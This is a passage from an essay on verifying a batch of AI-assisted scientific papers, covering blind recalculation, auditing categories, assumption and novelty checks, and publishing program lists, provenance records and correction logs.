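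| Independent recalculation, 16 papers | A graduate student, or an agent that sees only the question | Inputs, programs and both results | 96 |
| Assumptions, 16 papers | A specialist with no stake in the result | Each assumption, and what happens if it changes | 16 |
| Novelty, 16 papers | A specialist, with a model to search the literature | The searches and the closest earlier papers | 8 |
| Text and references | A program or a model, with a person to confirm its reports | A list of corrections | 4 |

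Shared tools come first because a fault in one can affect many papers, and a tester can run a program on cases with known answers without knowing population genetics or string theory.

The hour spent on each central claim keeps the checkers from recalculating the wrong thing. For a Feynman integral, the specialist can draw the diagram from the stated formula and compare every mass with the paper's description. This comparison can expose a wrong definition that the thirty-digit test would miss. The specialist can also remove a paper from the queue if nobody is likely to use its result.

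A recalculation can be much shorter than the original work if it targets one number that a wrong central claim would change. The person or agent doing it shouldn't know the published value. If the results differ, Schwartz's rules for auditing other people's numbers would work well for his own. Those rules require an audit to state the criterion it applied, the step where the discrepancy arises and its size, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it. Each audited number then goes into one of four classes: reproducible from the published inputs, determined only under unstated conventions, undetermined by what was published, or impossible to examine. With these classes, an auditor doesn't have to call a number wrong when the paper only omits an input.

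Reviewers should check the assumptions in the papers on ozone, Medicare and the Voynich manuscript before redoing the calculations, because the arithmetic is the least doubtful part. A program can do some of this work. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 economics articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100 per cent. A test like this can identify fragile results, but a specialist still has to judge whether the data belong in the analysis.

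Checking for novelty can wait because an old result may still be correct and useful. Checks of text and references take little expert time, so authors can run them before posting. In Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger recommends an AI check at that stage. In a calculation paper, the most useful things to look for are printed formulas that contradict each other, as in the C-parameter paper, or that differ from the program.

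### What to publish with a batch

The most useful record for a batch is a list of the programs and versions each paper uses. If somebody finds a bug in Annihilator, readers can see at once which results are in doubt. The toolkit paper lists the programs for each broad kind of calculation, and every program has a documentation page, but readers need a list for each paper.

Readers also need to be able to trace each important number to its source. BootLoops' working instructions recommend recording the source and precision of every reference value. Technion's *AI Science* describes a system called data-to-paper that applies a similar idea to whole manuscripts. Its agents turn raw data into a paper whose results readers can trace backwards. This makes it easier to find a number's source, but the data or method can still contain errors.

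Authors should also report what they abandoned. The BootLoops project began with about 400 candidate problems. Suppose work on 100 of them had led to wrong results, and their tests had caught 95 of those results. The final batch would then contain five flawed papers. Readers can't estimate this effect unless the authors report how many results failed and which tests they applied. The effect matters little for the thirty-digit test, but it could matter a great deal for a statistical argument about an old manuscript.

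The papers need permanent, numbered versions and a public list of corrections. Each entry should give the date, the error, the person who found it and the other papers it affects. The list should also include checks that found no error, with the name of the checker and the exact claim they tested. If five groups each picked six papers at random without knowing what the others had done, they would cover only about 21 or 22 different papers, whereas a shared list would let them cover 30.
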